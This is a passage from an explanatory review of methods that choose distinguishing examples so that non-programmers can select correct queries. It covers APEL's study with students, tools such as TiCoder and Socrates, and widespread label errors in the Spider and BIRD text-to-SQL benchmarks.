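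The general problem is NP-hard, and queries that count or average are especially difficult. If a query returns averages, removing almost any record changes the result. If it returns students with at least three courses, the example needs at least three courses. Miao and colleagues let the solver replace a threshold like this with a smaller number, which reduced the average example for one benchmark query from 25.3 records to 7.5. This works for explaining a mistake to a student, but a rater choosing between candidate queries would also have to see a changed request, and would then be judging slightly different queries.

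The method also compares only two queries at a time, so the smallest example it finds might distinguish between two unlikely candidates but not between any of the likely ones. According to Zhong and colleagues, it can't be adapted to maximise information gain and covers only a restricted family of queries. Their random search can score any query the computer can run.

Solvers can also build a database from scratch, which is useful if the queries return the same results on the existing data. *ParSEval* (Chen and Miao, 2025) works out the different situations each operation in a query could meet, then uses a solver to construct data that covers them. In experiments, it found more non-equivalent pairs of queries than earlier tools that generate test data, and was 21 times faster. It could also handle up to 40% more pairs than tools that try to prove two queries equivalent.

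An interactive version, which Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ParSEval*, describe, lets the user decide which assumptions the data must satisfy. Their example has a reference query that counts the schools in a county by name and a predicted query that counts them by code:

| Code | School | County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amador High | Amador |
| 2 | (empty) | Amador |
| 3 | Pioneer Elementary | Amador |

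SQL skips empty cells when counting, so the reference query returns 2 and the prediction returns 3. If the user specifies that every school has a name, both queries return the same count. Chen and colleagues built the tool for developers, who can decide whether the empty cell matters. A rater who saw only this table might well count the school with the missing name, answer 3, and reject the reference query.

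Data from a solver can also look strange. Miao and colleagues complained that counterexamples from two older tools could contain arbitrary values that meant nothing to the user. A solver finds values that satisfy its constraints, and it is hard to write a constraint that makes the data look like a real school's.

### Other kinds of program

Distinguishing examples are much easier to find for some kinds of program than for SQL. A *regular expression* is a pattern that accepts or rejects strings of text, so an example is a string, and the rater says whether the pattern should accept it. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 propose patterns for English descriptions. For every pair of candidates, they sampled 200 strings that one accepted and the other rejected. They pooled the strings and picked the one with the highest information gain, or the shortest if several tied.

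After at most three answers from a simulated rater, this method selected the right pattern for 77% of the descriptions, the most that its candidates allowed. A simpler method, which only asked about strings that the most probable candidate accepted, reached 68%, and the model without any questions reached 64%. The chosen strings were also shorter, averaging 5.3 characters compared with 11.6.

Another approach trains a neural network to write the examples, which avoids a new search for every request. *Neural Program Synthesis with Query* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for Karel, a teaching language that controls a robot on a grid. The network represents each program as a point and each set of examples as a probability distribution covering the programs that fit it. Every new example narrows the distribution. Training rewards examples whose distribution gives a high probability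 to the correct program and a low one to the others, which approximately maximises expected information gain. The training optimises the whole series of examples together, to avoid some of the mistakes of choosing each one greedily.

They then trained a program-writing model on five examples per task and checked its programs on 95 more. It got 33.1% of the programs right with random examples, 46.6% with the network's examples, and 48.5% with examples designed to exercise most branches of the correct program. Designing those examples requires already knowing the program. With a second model, the network's examples did slightly better than the designed ones (48.5% versus 47.6%).

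In these experiments, the correct program supplied every answer, and the training did not reward the network for choosing examples that a person could read. A network that chooses examples for non-expert raters would need such a reward. Without it, the network might produce robot worlds that are very informative but too tedious to trace easily by hand.

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) argued that there was no solver to find distinguishing inputs for general-purpose languages such as Python. The first version of TiCoder, presented in that paper, used the language model instead. The model receives the request and an unfinished test to complete. In place of the missing function, it sees either an empty placeholder or one of the candidate programs. TiCoder then alters some of the tests and ranks the tests by running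 the candidates on them.

One request was for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. The description doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed, and a user who wants exactly two would answer no. In tests with Codex and a simulated user on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, one such question raised the share of correct first suggestions by 22 percentage points, and five questions raised it by 38 points.

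Inputs from a language model may look more natural than random ones, but when the model is only completing a test, its inputs aren't chosen to separate the candidates. The method therefore depends on some of the suggested tests happening to be useful. Some suggestions also make no sense, such as a claim about the square root of −4 for a function that only accepts positive numbers. Lahiri and colleagues let the user answer "undefined" to these, and TiCoder then keeps all the candidates and moves on to another test.

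## Can people who cannot program pick the right program this way?

The best evidence about real raters comes from one experiment in Zhong and colleagues' *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Eleven university students who had never used SQL answered APEL's questions about 240 requests. The queries APEL selected based on their answers were correct for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for the queries Codex ranked most probable. Database experts had labelled the same requests for Spider's release in 2018, and 75% of their labels were correct.

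### How the study worked

The 240 requests came from Spider's development set, which has 1,034 requests in 20 subject areas. The researchers used half of the set to develop the interface, the search program and the prompts for Codex. They drew the 240 from the other half, balancing them across subject areas.

The 16 candidates for each request came from 4,000 queries sampled from Codex, 20 from each of 200 prompts. Each prompt included four or eight other requests about the same database, along with the experts' queries for them, so Codex had examples of how people had queried that database before.

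None of the students had or were pursuing a computer science degree. They first watched a 12-minute video about the task and how tables refer to one another. The video included advice such as counting two singers with the same name as two people, and accepting a table's contents even if they place Brazil in Europe. For each question, the students saw the request, the tables and up to six possible results, plus an option for "none of these", and had four minutes to answer.

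Students worked in units of 30 requests, and each unit took one to two hours. A unit paid $15, plus $5 if more than 85% of the student's answers agreed with the researchers' reference or $10 if more than 95% did. Students could do as many units as they liked and completed 20 in total, so each request had 2.5 raters on average. Raters answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, on databases with about 8 records. APEL stopped after three questions, or sooner if one candidate passed 90% probability or it could not find another useful table.

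APEL chose tables for each student without using other students' answers to the same request, and combined everyone's answers only at the end. This gave up some information, since two students might answer the same question, but it provided several separate runs for each request.

### Accuracy by difficulty

Spider sorts its requests into four levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct queries at each level:

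| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Students using APEL | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |

The students were more accurate than Codex at every difficulty level. The gain was largest on hard requests, at 30 points, and was only 5 points on easy requests, where Codex made fewer errors. On extra-hard requests accuracy rose by 11 points, but the highest accuracy possible from choosing among the candidate programs was only 69%.

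The students and the experts had equal overall scores, but the students did 10 points better on hard requests, 10 points worse on easy ones and slightly worse on extra-hard ones. With 240 requests, the margin of error on a score of 75% is about five or six points either way, so the overall scores are less exact than they look. The gain over Codex is still much larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

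Individual students chose the right option for 72% of the questions. When Zhong and colleagues used the answers of one randomly chosen student per request and eliminated every candidate that conflicted with them, overall accuracy was 67%. It was 75% when they combined several students' answers and allowed for mistakes. On easy requests, the single-student method scored 75%, slightly less than Codex's first choice.

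### Why the simulated results are higher

With a simulated rater, APEL's accuracy was 91%, compared with 86% for Spider's original databases and 72% for Codex's first choice. APEL needed 1.8 questions per request on average. The original databases did better on easy requests (98% compared with APEL's 93%) but much worse on hard ones (83% compared with 97%).

The difference between 91% and 75% can't be attributed to human mistakes, because the two experiments used different reference labels. The simulation treated Spider's original queries as correct and used them both to generate the rater's answers and to mark those answers.

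The original labels could not be used to compare students with experts, because the experts would have scored 100% by definition. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked the labels of the 240 requests and corrected 61 of them. Measured against the corrected labels, Codex's accuracy was 59% instead of 72%. The human study also used a smaller sample of requests, which may explain part of the drop. Codex's prompts also contained Spider's own queries, so Codex probably repeated some of the experts' habits, which counted as correct in the simulation but as errors after the correction.

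### Errors in the expert labels

Many of the 61 corrected queries look right to a reader and return the right result on most databases. One request was "List singer names and number of concerts for each singer." Suppose that the database contains two singers, Ana and Ben, and these concert records:

| Singer | Concert |
|---|---|
| Ana | Spring Gala |
| Ana | Summer Festival |

The correct result is 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben, but Spider's query returns only Ana. It combines the two tables with an `INNER JOIN`, which keeps only the singers who appear in both, so it drops singers with no concerts, such as Ben. Changing the one word `INNER` to `LEFT` would have kept him in the result.

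Ties caused similar errors. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query sorted people by age and returned the first name. If two people share the lowest age, the query returns only one of them, but people answering APEL's questions preferred to see both.

Other queries failed on values that the experts had not allowed for. A query for countries with a republican government looked for the exact word "Republic" and missed countries listed as "Federal Republic". Empty cells also caused errors, since a query for the highest value in a column should skip them.

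A few requests had no correct query. One was "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", for a table that gave the founding year of each orchestra and the name of its recording company. The expert's query returned the company that recorded the oldest orchestra. The right answer is that the table doesn't contain the information, but neither Spider nor APEL had a label for this. One student pointed out the problem in a comment.

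Some of these errors came from a deliberate policy. According to Zhong and colleagues, Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries because the models of 2018 could barely learn anything more complicated. This did little harm to comparisons between models, because the training and test data followed the same conventions, but it does more harm when someone runs the queries on real data. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

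Whether a query that ignores ties is wrong also depends on the convention. According to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD, a newer collection of database requests, has since July 2023 accepted queries for requests of this kind whether or not they include tied results. Under that rule, Spider's experts would have scored somewhat higher than 75%.

### How fair is the comparison with experts?

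The experts' 75% is the share of their labels that the researchers left unchanged, 179 out of 240, so it depends on how the researchers decided what to correct. Two researchers answered APEL's questions about all 240 requests and discussed any disagreements. When their agreed answer conflicted with Spider's query, they examined the query and replaced it only if they thought their answer was strictly better. They also wrote down their reasons.

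This procedure could have favoured the students. The researchers and the students answered questions from the same tool, so they may have noticed the same problems and missed the same ones. The researchers had also made the training video, which taught the students how to handle some doubtful cases. If a student's last answer about a request disagreed with Spider's query, the interface asked why the student had not chosen that query's result. This question may have taught students something about how Spider's experts read requests, and the interface could not ask it about new requests that have no labels yet.

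Other parts of the procedure favoured the experts. When a request was ambiguous, the researchers kept the original label, so a student who chose another reasonable reading was marked wrong. Any expert error that APEL's tables didn't expose also stayed in the reference and counted as correct. It isn't clear which effect was larger. A group of database experts who had never seen APEL could have made a more independent reference.

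The students also had help that Spider's experts did not. They selected from candidates produced by Codex, the seed model, and a computer found revealing tables for them. So the result doesn't imply that a student understands a database as well as an expert. The study did not test experts using APEL or experts reading Codex's candidates directly. Experts using APEL might have beaten both groups, and comparing them with students under equal conditions would show how much expertise still matters.

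The comparison with Codex is cleaner, because APEL started from Codex's own candidates and both were scored against the same reference. The students' answers improved the selection by 16 points. This is strong evidence that people who can't read SQL can help identify the correct query, at least when they are university students and the requests are in English.

APEL's larger purpose was to produce training data, but Zhong and colleagues did not retrain a model with it. They describe how a model could learn from the selected queries or from the final probabilities of all the candidates. A quarter of the selected queries were still wrong, and training on them might teach a model the same mistakes.

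They also did not compare the cost with that of hiring experts. The students' base pay came to $1.25 per request, and their total pay would have been $2.08 if every student had earned the full bonus. Together, the students spent about five to ten minutes on each request. These figures leave out computing time, the researchers' work on the interface, and the expert-written queries about each database that the seed model needs. An expert with a good model might now write and check a simple query in less time than the students took.

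### Text-to-SQL models since Codex

Models have become much better at writing SQL since the study. On BIRD, whose databases are larger and messier than Spider's, Codex scored 36.5% in February 2023. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported Google's figure of 80.0% for Gemini-SQL2, which is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%.

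The original Spider is now fairly easy. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.6% on it. The successor benchmark, Spider 2.0, uses company databases that often have over 1,000 columns, and its queries can exceed 100 lines. On the version hosted by the data company Snowflake, GPT-4o scored 13.0% with the benchmark's basic agent, but by the end of May 2026 the best system scored 90.3%.

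Such scores depend on the accuracy of the labels used to compute them. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SALUS* that 27% of the labels in Spider's development set are wrong, close to the 25% that the APEL researchers corrected in their sample. The SALUS system has several language models write queries for each request and learns when disagreement between these queries and the label is likely to indicate an error. It performed well on 298 hand-checked BIRD requests, but Zhou, Colaco and colleagues did not check the 27% estimate for Spider by hand to the same extent.

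Estimates for BIRD's development set vary more:

| Source of the estimate | Labels with errors |
|---|---|
| An earlier audit that used language models and manual checks | 7% |
| Manual check of 200 requests by Zhou and colleagues | 34% |
| SALUS, on the full set | 37% |
| An earlier manual audit, which Zhou and colleagues cite | 50% |

The auditors used different methods and different definitions of an error, so their figures don't all measure the same thing. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a broad definition that included ambiguous requests and false background information. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD's smaller Mini-Dev set and 62.8% of the 121 examples with public queries in the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0. The Spider 2.0 team updated its queries in October 2025, after that audit.

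Some of these errors have little to do with SQL. One BIRD request was about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the label used a column for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. A teacher who has never seen a query might well catch this if shown a table where the kindergarten numbers change the answer.

Corrections can greatly change the scores. Jin and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 BIRD requests and corrected 48 of them. The accuracy of one system, CHESS, then rose from 62% to 81%, while four of the 16 systems scored lower. For six requests, a wrong query returned the same result as the right one on the original database, so the researchers also changed the data, in effect adding distinguishing examples to the benchmark.

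Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are marked. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that the same system scored 82.5% on BIRD when a language model judged its answers, but 54.4% when they had to match the results of BIRD's queries. Some answers that failed to match may have differed only in form, and a language model can accept wrong answers, so the true accuracy may lie between the two.

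BIRD's team ran an expert review in November 2025, but Zhou and colleagues found that 47 of the 68 errors in their sample remained. Given such errors, matching the accuracy of Spider's original experts is a lower standard than it seemed in 2023.

The evidence that clean labels are worth having is now stronger. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts put each of 2,500 BIRD training examples through two to four rounds of manual correction. The experts found errors in 61% of them. A model trained on the corrected examples was 11% to 16% more accurate than one trained on BIRD's original data.

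With further changes to the training, their best model scored 93.0% to 94.2% on two expert-corrected versions of BIRD's Mini-Dev set when it voted among 16 of its own queries. Human performance is usually given as 92.96%, but that figure comes from BIRD's original test set, so the comparison is approximate. APEL was built to obtain better training labels, and these results support that goal. They don't show that labels from non-experts would be clean enough, because the experts in this project checked each example much more thoroughly than the students could.

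### What a stronger seed model would change

A better seed model would include the correct query in its list more often but leave less for raters to improve. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to its first choice and 10% to a single rival, and a rater picks the right one of two results 85% of the time. If the rater chooses the rival's result, the first choice falls to 61%, and APEL still keeps it. A second answer favoring the rival, on another table, would lower the first choice to 22%, and APEL would select the rival instead.

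This protects a correct first choice from one careless answer, but it also increases the number of answers needed to correct a confident model. If the model's 90% is too high, raters also have to overcome that error. The study can't show how large the gain would be today, because its students worked only with Codex's candidates and probabilities.

Raters like these may also struggle with the requests that current models still get wrong. The students used databases with about eight records and had relatively simple requests. For a company database with 1,000 columns, a small example might still distinguish the candidate programs, but the rater would need to know what the relevant columns mean. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who don't know SQL.

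### Has anyone repeated the study?

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication in which non-programmers choose between the results of candidate queries. *Active Programming by Example with a Natural Language Prior* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) reports the same 75% and 59%, but it is an earlier version of the same work.

The later study with the most similar participants is *SQLucid* (2024). Half of its 30 participants had never used SQL. The participants worked with explanations of the queries rather than judging results on specially chosen tables. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), people narrowed down a set of candidate queries through a series of choices, which is closer to APEL's loop, but all 12 participants already knew some SQL.

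Other recent studies also recruited people who mainly had some knowledge of databases. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) tested 20 people who could use SQL and explicitly makes no claim about those who can't. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), half of the 16 participants had less than a year of SQL experience, but they were asked to repair queries. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) asked 12 Adobe employees, who rated themselves from beginner to advanced, to create labelled examples with a model's help.

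Zhou and colleagues describe a system called SQLDriller, whose procedure is close to APEL's but uses a language model as the rater instead of students. It generates ten varied queries for a request and builds databases on which their results differ. The language model then answers the request directly from each database, and the system counts how often each query's result matches the model's answer.

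In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SQLDriller was much worse at finding BIRD's label errors than SALUS or a simple majority vote among four models. It had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.92 for SALUS and 0.89 for the vote. F1 combines the share of errors a system finds with the share of its flagged items that are actually errors. The test included errors that SQLDriller was not designed to find, because it assumes that the request and the database description are correct.

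## What form should the question to the rater take?

In the APEL study, students chose among the results of the candidate queries. A tool could instead ask raters to write the result themselves, accept or reject a single proposed result, or choose among descriptions of what the query should do. The form of the question affects how much information an answer provides and how likely the rater is to answer correctly.

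### Four ways to ask about one request

Take the request "Who is the youngest person?" and a club with three members, listed in the order they joined:

| Name | Age |
|---|---|
| Ana | 19 |
| Ben | 19 |
| Chloe | 30 |

Suppose the seed model offers three candidates. Query G returns everyone with the lowest age, query J returns only the first such person it finds, and query K returns the newest member. Their priors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The user wants everyone who shares the lowest age, so G is correct. These are the four forms, with the expected information gain for a perfect rater:

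| Form | Question | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the result | What should the query return? | 1.52 |
| Accept or reject a result | Should the query return "Ana"? | 0.97 |
| Choose among results | Should it return "Ana and Ben", "Ana" or "Chloe"? | 1.52 |
| Choose among descriptions | If several people share the lowest age and the newest member is older, should it return all of them, one of them, or the newest member? | 1.52 |

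Supplying the result takes the most work. The rater has to read the table, notice the tie and write down both names. If the rater writes only "Ana", the tool can't tell whether they wanted one name or overlooked Ben. But if a free answer matches none of the candidates, the tool can tell that either the rater made a mistake or the list contains no correct query. A multiple-choice question can reveal this only if it includes a "none of these" option.

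Accepting or rejecting a proposed result is the easiest task for the rater, but it gives the least information. A "no" to "Ana" eliminates J and leaves both G and K. The proposed result can also sway the rater. Ana is 19 and nobody is younger, so a hurried rater may accept "Ana" without noticing that Ben ties with her. Showing "Ana" next to "Ana and Ben" makes the tie much harder to miss.

A description states the tie directly, so the rater has no table to read, and the answer applies to every club with such a tie. But the rater has to imagine the situation and understand the wording, and the wording has to describe correctly what the queries do. Choosing among results avoids that last problem, because the results come from running the queries.

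Extra options are worth having only if raters can choose among them accurately enough. Suppose raters answer the accept-or-reject question correctly 95% of the time, which yields 0.69 bits of information. To match that, they would have to pick the right one of the three results about 82% of the time, assuming their mistakes are split equally between the two wrong ones.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, describe the extreme case, a question that lists every candidate solution and asks which one is right. A single answer would identify the right solution, but the user would have to examine every candidate. They recommend questions that have few possible answers and split the candidates evenly. Their score subtracts the effort of answering from the information gain, though for simplicity their experiments assumed that every question took the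 same effort.

### Accepting or rejecting a test

TiCoder, the tool for Python programmers from Fakhoury and colleagues, uses accept-or-reject questions. A language model writes both the candidate programs and the tests, and each question is about the test with the best split ratio. After a set number of questions, the user receives the approved tests and the programs that fit all the answers, starting with those that pass the most tests.

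In a second variant, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output. Suppose the function should find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 0, 1, 3, three candidate programs return 2, 3 and 4. The test gives 3 as the output. If the user only answers "no", that removes the program that returns 3. If the user also corrects the output to 2, that removes the program that returns 4 as well.

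Fakhoury and colleagues tried both kinds of question with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities, 11 of whom had used Python for more than five years. Each participant did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five programs, one correct and four with mistakes made by GPT-3.5. The first assistant showed all five programs at once. The other two first asked about two tests, then showed only the programs that fitted the answers, usually three or four. One of these two asked participants to judge a claimed output, while the other showed only the input and always required them to supply the output.

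| | No questions | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Mental load (0–100, self-reported) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Correctness depended on both the answers about the tests and the final choice of program. The gain from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the gain from 40% to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load. The differences in time could be due to chance, so the study found no evidence that answering questions slowed people down overall.

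The 84% was not due to the questions alone. Participants who answered them had fewer programs to read afterwards and two ready-made tests to run. The researchers had also chosen tests that exposed at least one faulty program, which a tool can't guarantee in normal use.

One test allows a closer comparison of the two forms. The task was to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too.

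People did reject wrong proposals in another task, where the function should accept only lowercase words joined by an underscore. One test wrongly showed the function accepting `Hello_world`, and everyone who judged that test rejected it. Of the five people who instead had to supply the output themselves, one got it wrong.

In the third task, participants answered every question about tests correctly in both forms, but two who had supplied outputs still chose a faulty program. Part of the 20-point gap between the forms therefore came from reading code rather than answering questions. With 15 participants doing one task in each condition, the gap is also too uncertain to show that asking people to accept or reject outputs is generally better than asking them to supply outputs.

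### Simulated answers favour the harder question

The ranking reverses with a simulated rater. Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder with seven language models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, and used the reference programs to answer the questions. Before any questions, the first suggestion was correct 45% of the time on average. This rose to 71% with five accept-or-reject questions, and to 78% when the simulated rater also corrected the outputs of rejected tests.

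These averages come from the paper's full table of results. They give a gain of 33.5 percentage points for the second variant, well below the headline figure of 45.97 in the abstract and 45.73 in the introduction. The text refers to four models but the table lists seven, and the four older ones alone gained about 44 points. The headline figure may have been calculated before the three chat models were added, which started from higher scores and had less room to improve.

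The paper also claims the accept-or-reject variant always stays within 9% of the other. This isn't true of the weaker models. With CodeGen-6B, a small open model, accuracy on HumanEval after five questions was 30% in one variant and 48% in the other. For the three chat models, the difference was about three points or less. All of these models are now old, but the pattern suggests corrections matter less for stronger models.

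Kobalczyk and colleagues compared two similar forms of question in their own simulation on programming tasks. One proposed a test to confirm or reject, and the other gave an input and asked for the output. After four questions, asking for the output could lead to more accurate programs, as the theory predicts. The answers again came from running reference programs, and the researchers note that supplying an output would probably take a person more effort than judging a test.

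Supplying an output is as easy for a simulated rater as accepting one, but the programmers made more mistakes when they had to supply outputs, especially in unusual cases. These are often the cases that distinguish between programs, so the extra information may be hardest to get where it is most needed.

Users could also write tests in advance instead of answering questions. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated this by putting all of a task's reference tests into the prompt for GPT-4-32k, which then solved 80.9% of the MBPP tasks. Without those tests, it solved 81.6% after a single accept-or-reject question. One well-chosen question therefore worked about as well as several tests that users would have had to think of themselves.

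### Choosing among descriptions of behaviour

TiCoder's questions concern one input at a time, while those in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cover a whole class of inputs. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one for each original row? The paper's tool, Socrates, builds such questions from the candidate programs.

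In one example, three programs add the first two columns of a table and put the sums in a new column. Program 1 keeps every row. Program 2 first removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and program 3 first removes rows with a zero there. For each pair of programs, Socrates works out conditions under which their outputs must differ. A constraint solver combines these into one condition that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for every extra detail.

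Here the condition is that the table has two rows and two columns, with −1 at the top of the first column and 0 below it. The second column can contain anything, so the condition covers an unlimited number of tables. Socrates then works out what each program would do with any such table and groups the programs that would do the same thing. If there are too many groups, it merges them into a few options of roughly equal size, typically three or four.

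The last step is to find the shortest statement that is true of one option and false of the others. In this case, the options are:

- The output has two rows.
- The output has one row, and its first cell contains 0.
- The output has one row, and its first cell contains −1.

None of them mentions the sum, because all three programs calculate it the same way. GPT-4o turns the logical formulas into English.

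A question's score is its worst-case elimination minus a penalty for complexity, which depends, for instance, on the number of separate statements in the question. Searching for the best condition and options together would take too long, so Socrates chooses the condition first and can therefore miss a question with a better overall score.

The complexity penalty matters in practice. When Barnaby and colleagues replaced the search for the shortest statements with a simpler method, the answer options became almost three times as complex. But counting statements measures a question's length, not whether people find it clear. The English translation is another weak point, since nothing formally checks that it matches the formula. The researchers consider this risk negligible because the formulas use a small, fixed vocabulary.

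### Socrates with real people

Barnaby and colleagues tested the questions on 18 computer science students with programming experience. The tasks involved tables, JSON (a text format for nested data), image editing and image search. Each student worked in three of the four areas, doing one task with Socrates and one with an older tool that gave an input and asked for the correct result. Before answering, the students read a short description of the task and saw a worked example.

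| Tasks | Correct, descriptions | Correct, supplied results | Time, descriptions | Time, supplied results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 61 s | 99 s |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% | 60 s | 71 s |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 46 s | 39 s |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 26 s | 21 s |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48 s | 56 s |

The paper reports that students were 38% more accurate in relative terms with multiple-choice questions, a difference of 24 percentage points. The accuracy gain is statistically significant overall, but the time saved is significant only for tables, where students often had to type the whole output.

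The table tasks are the most relevant to database queries, and there the gap was only seven points. A typical mistake was to miscount. One student, asked to count the messages each address had received, wrote 2 instead of 3 in an otherwise correct table. Choosing from a list of complete tables might have prevented this mistake just as well as a description did.

The larger gaps in the image tasks came partly from replacing photos with text, not just from offering a choice. Students who supplied results had to find the right objects in real photos, including a small bicycle partly hidden in the background, and the object detector had missed two other bicycles. The multiple-choice questions described imaginary photos in words, so students answering them didn't have to spot the objects.

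Some "mistakes" may also have been reasonable interpretations. In one JSON task, students had to match each object's name with its ID. One object had no ID. A student left it out, while the reference program included it with an empty value. The task description leaves it unclear which is right. Asking "What should happen to objects without an ID?" would have exposed the ambiguity.

Guessing also affects the two accuracy scores differently, since a student who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time but will almost never guess a whole table correctly. A mistyped table will often match none of the candidate programs, so a tool could detect the mistake and ask again, but it couldn't detect a wrong choice from the list.

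The study's main limitation is that no students chose among results on a concrete input, as APEL's raters did. It compared choosing a description with supplying a result, so it can't show whether students did better at choosing because they had options or because the options were descriptions.

### Why the older tools failed in simulation

Barnaby and colleagues also ran Socrates on 157 tasks with a simulated rater that always answered correctly, and Socrates found the right program every time. On the table and JSON tasks, the older tools SampleSy and LearnSy found it 77.5% and 76.2% of the time. SmartLabel, from the 2025 study of programs that contain neural networks, found it for 85.5% of the image tasks. The correct program was always among the candidates, so none of these failures came from the candidate ceiling.

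Most of the failures came from relying on a fixed set of inputs. The older tools asked questions until the remaining programs gave the same results on every input in the set, then picked one of those programs at random. But programs that agree on 75 tables can still differ on another one, such as a table with a tie. SmartLabel occasionally failed because its estimate of what the neural networks might have got wrong was too narrow.

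The size of Socrates' lead depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. For tables and JSON, they created the inputs themselves and chose the largest set for which every tool could produce a question within ten seconds. More inputs would have made the older tools more accurate but slower. Asking about examples also doesn't require fixed inputs, since APEL builds new databases as it goes.

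Socrates needed about as many questions as competing tools in three of the four areas. For JSON it needed 5.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for SampleSy and 3.4 for LearnSy, but those tools often stopped before finding the right program. Socrates's guarantee is also limited because it examines only a fixed number of repetitions when a program repeats an operation, so the researchers checked by hand that the final programs were correct.

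### Asking what the request means

A tool can also ask about the words of the request. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, use the example "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." Their system has a language model write several queries, finds the places where they differ and asks the user about one of them. Their illustration has four candidates:

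| Query | Columns | Joined | Department | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | after 1 January 2020 | sales | 0.4 |
| 2 | ID and name | after 1 January 2020 | sales | 0.2 |
| 3 | all | from 1 January 2021 | sales | 0.2 |
| 4 | ID and name | from 1 January 2021 | sales or marketing | 0.2 |

The entropy of the candidate queries is 1.92 bits. A question about the department separates query 4 (probability 0.2) from the rest (0.8) and gains 0.72 bits. A question about the date splits them 0.6 to 0.4 and gains 0.97 bits. A question about the columns gains the same amount, although most users would probably care more about who is on the list than about how many columns it has.

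Such questions need no example data, but they are easy to word badly. For the date, Qiu and colleagues suggest asking whether "after 2020" means "> 2020" or "≥ 2020". A person who doesn't program may not know the second symbol. The symbols also don't clearly express the choice in the table, which is whether to include people who joined during 2020. An example would make the choice concrete: "Maya joined the sales team in June 2020. Should she be on the list?"

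The system finds the differences by comparing the text of the queries, so it can waste a question on two queries that always return the same results.

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on 290 Spider requests for which the model gave its most likely query a probability below 70%. With their way of choosing questions, 76.6% of the final queries returned the right result, compared with 73.4% for the best of four simpler rules, a difference of about nine requests. On Spider 2.0, adding the questions raised the score of the best system they tried from 24.9% to 27.9%.

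They also used AmbiQT, a collection of deliberately ambiguous requests. When the ambiguity was about which column the user meant, their system scored 59.4% and the best rival scored 48.6%. The comparison is uneven because the rivals had to guess, while their system received answers taken from AmbiQT's own labels. The paper reports no tests with real users and leaves the problem of incorrect or ambiguous replies to future work.

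Kobalczyk and colleagues studied questions in ordinary language with a guessing game, in which one language model had to identify an animal by asking GPT-4o-mini yes-or-no questions. In the simplest version, the guessing model wrote a question directly. In another, it first listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, then wrote five questions and asked the one that split the list most evenly. This version narrowed down the animals faster, though its advantage was smaller with GPT-4o-mini as the guesser than with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

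The two papers report different results on whether to trust the model's probabilities. In the animal game, treating all the listed animals as equally likely worked much better than weighting them by the model's probabilities. For database queries, Qiu and colleagues got their best results by using the model's probabilities. The tasks and models were different, so both findings may be right, but the difference is a reason to check a seed model's priors before using them to choose questions.

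### What a direct comparison would need

None of these four papers directly compares the forms with raters who cannot program. Fakhoury and colleagues tested programmers, Barnaby and colleagues tested computer science students, and the other two papers used simulated answers. The APEL students were not programmers, but they only chose among results. Their accuracy can't fairly be compared with the 88.5% for descriptions, because the people, tasks and questions differed.

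Programming experience could matter more for some forms than for others. Programmers are used to thinking about general rules and unusual cases, which should help them with descriptions. Non-programmers might find a small table easier, or they might prefer a plain sentence to a table full of numbers.

A direct test would randomly assign non-programmers to question forms, keeping the requests, candidates and priors the same. It should measure how often each form leads to the correct candidate within a fixed amount of the rater's time. Counting only correct answers would favour easy questions that do little to distinguish the candidates, and comparing forms after the same number of questions would favour those that take longer to answer.

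## When can a non-expert judge an example reliably?

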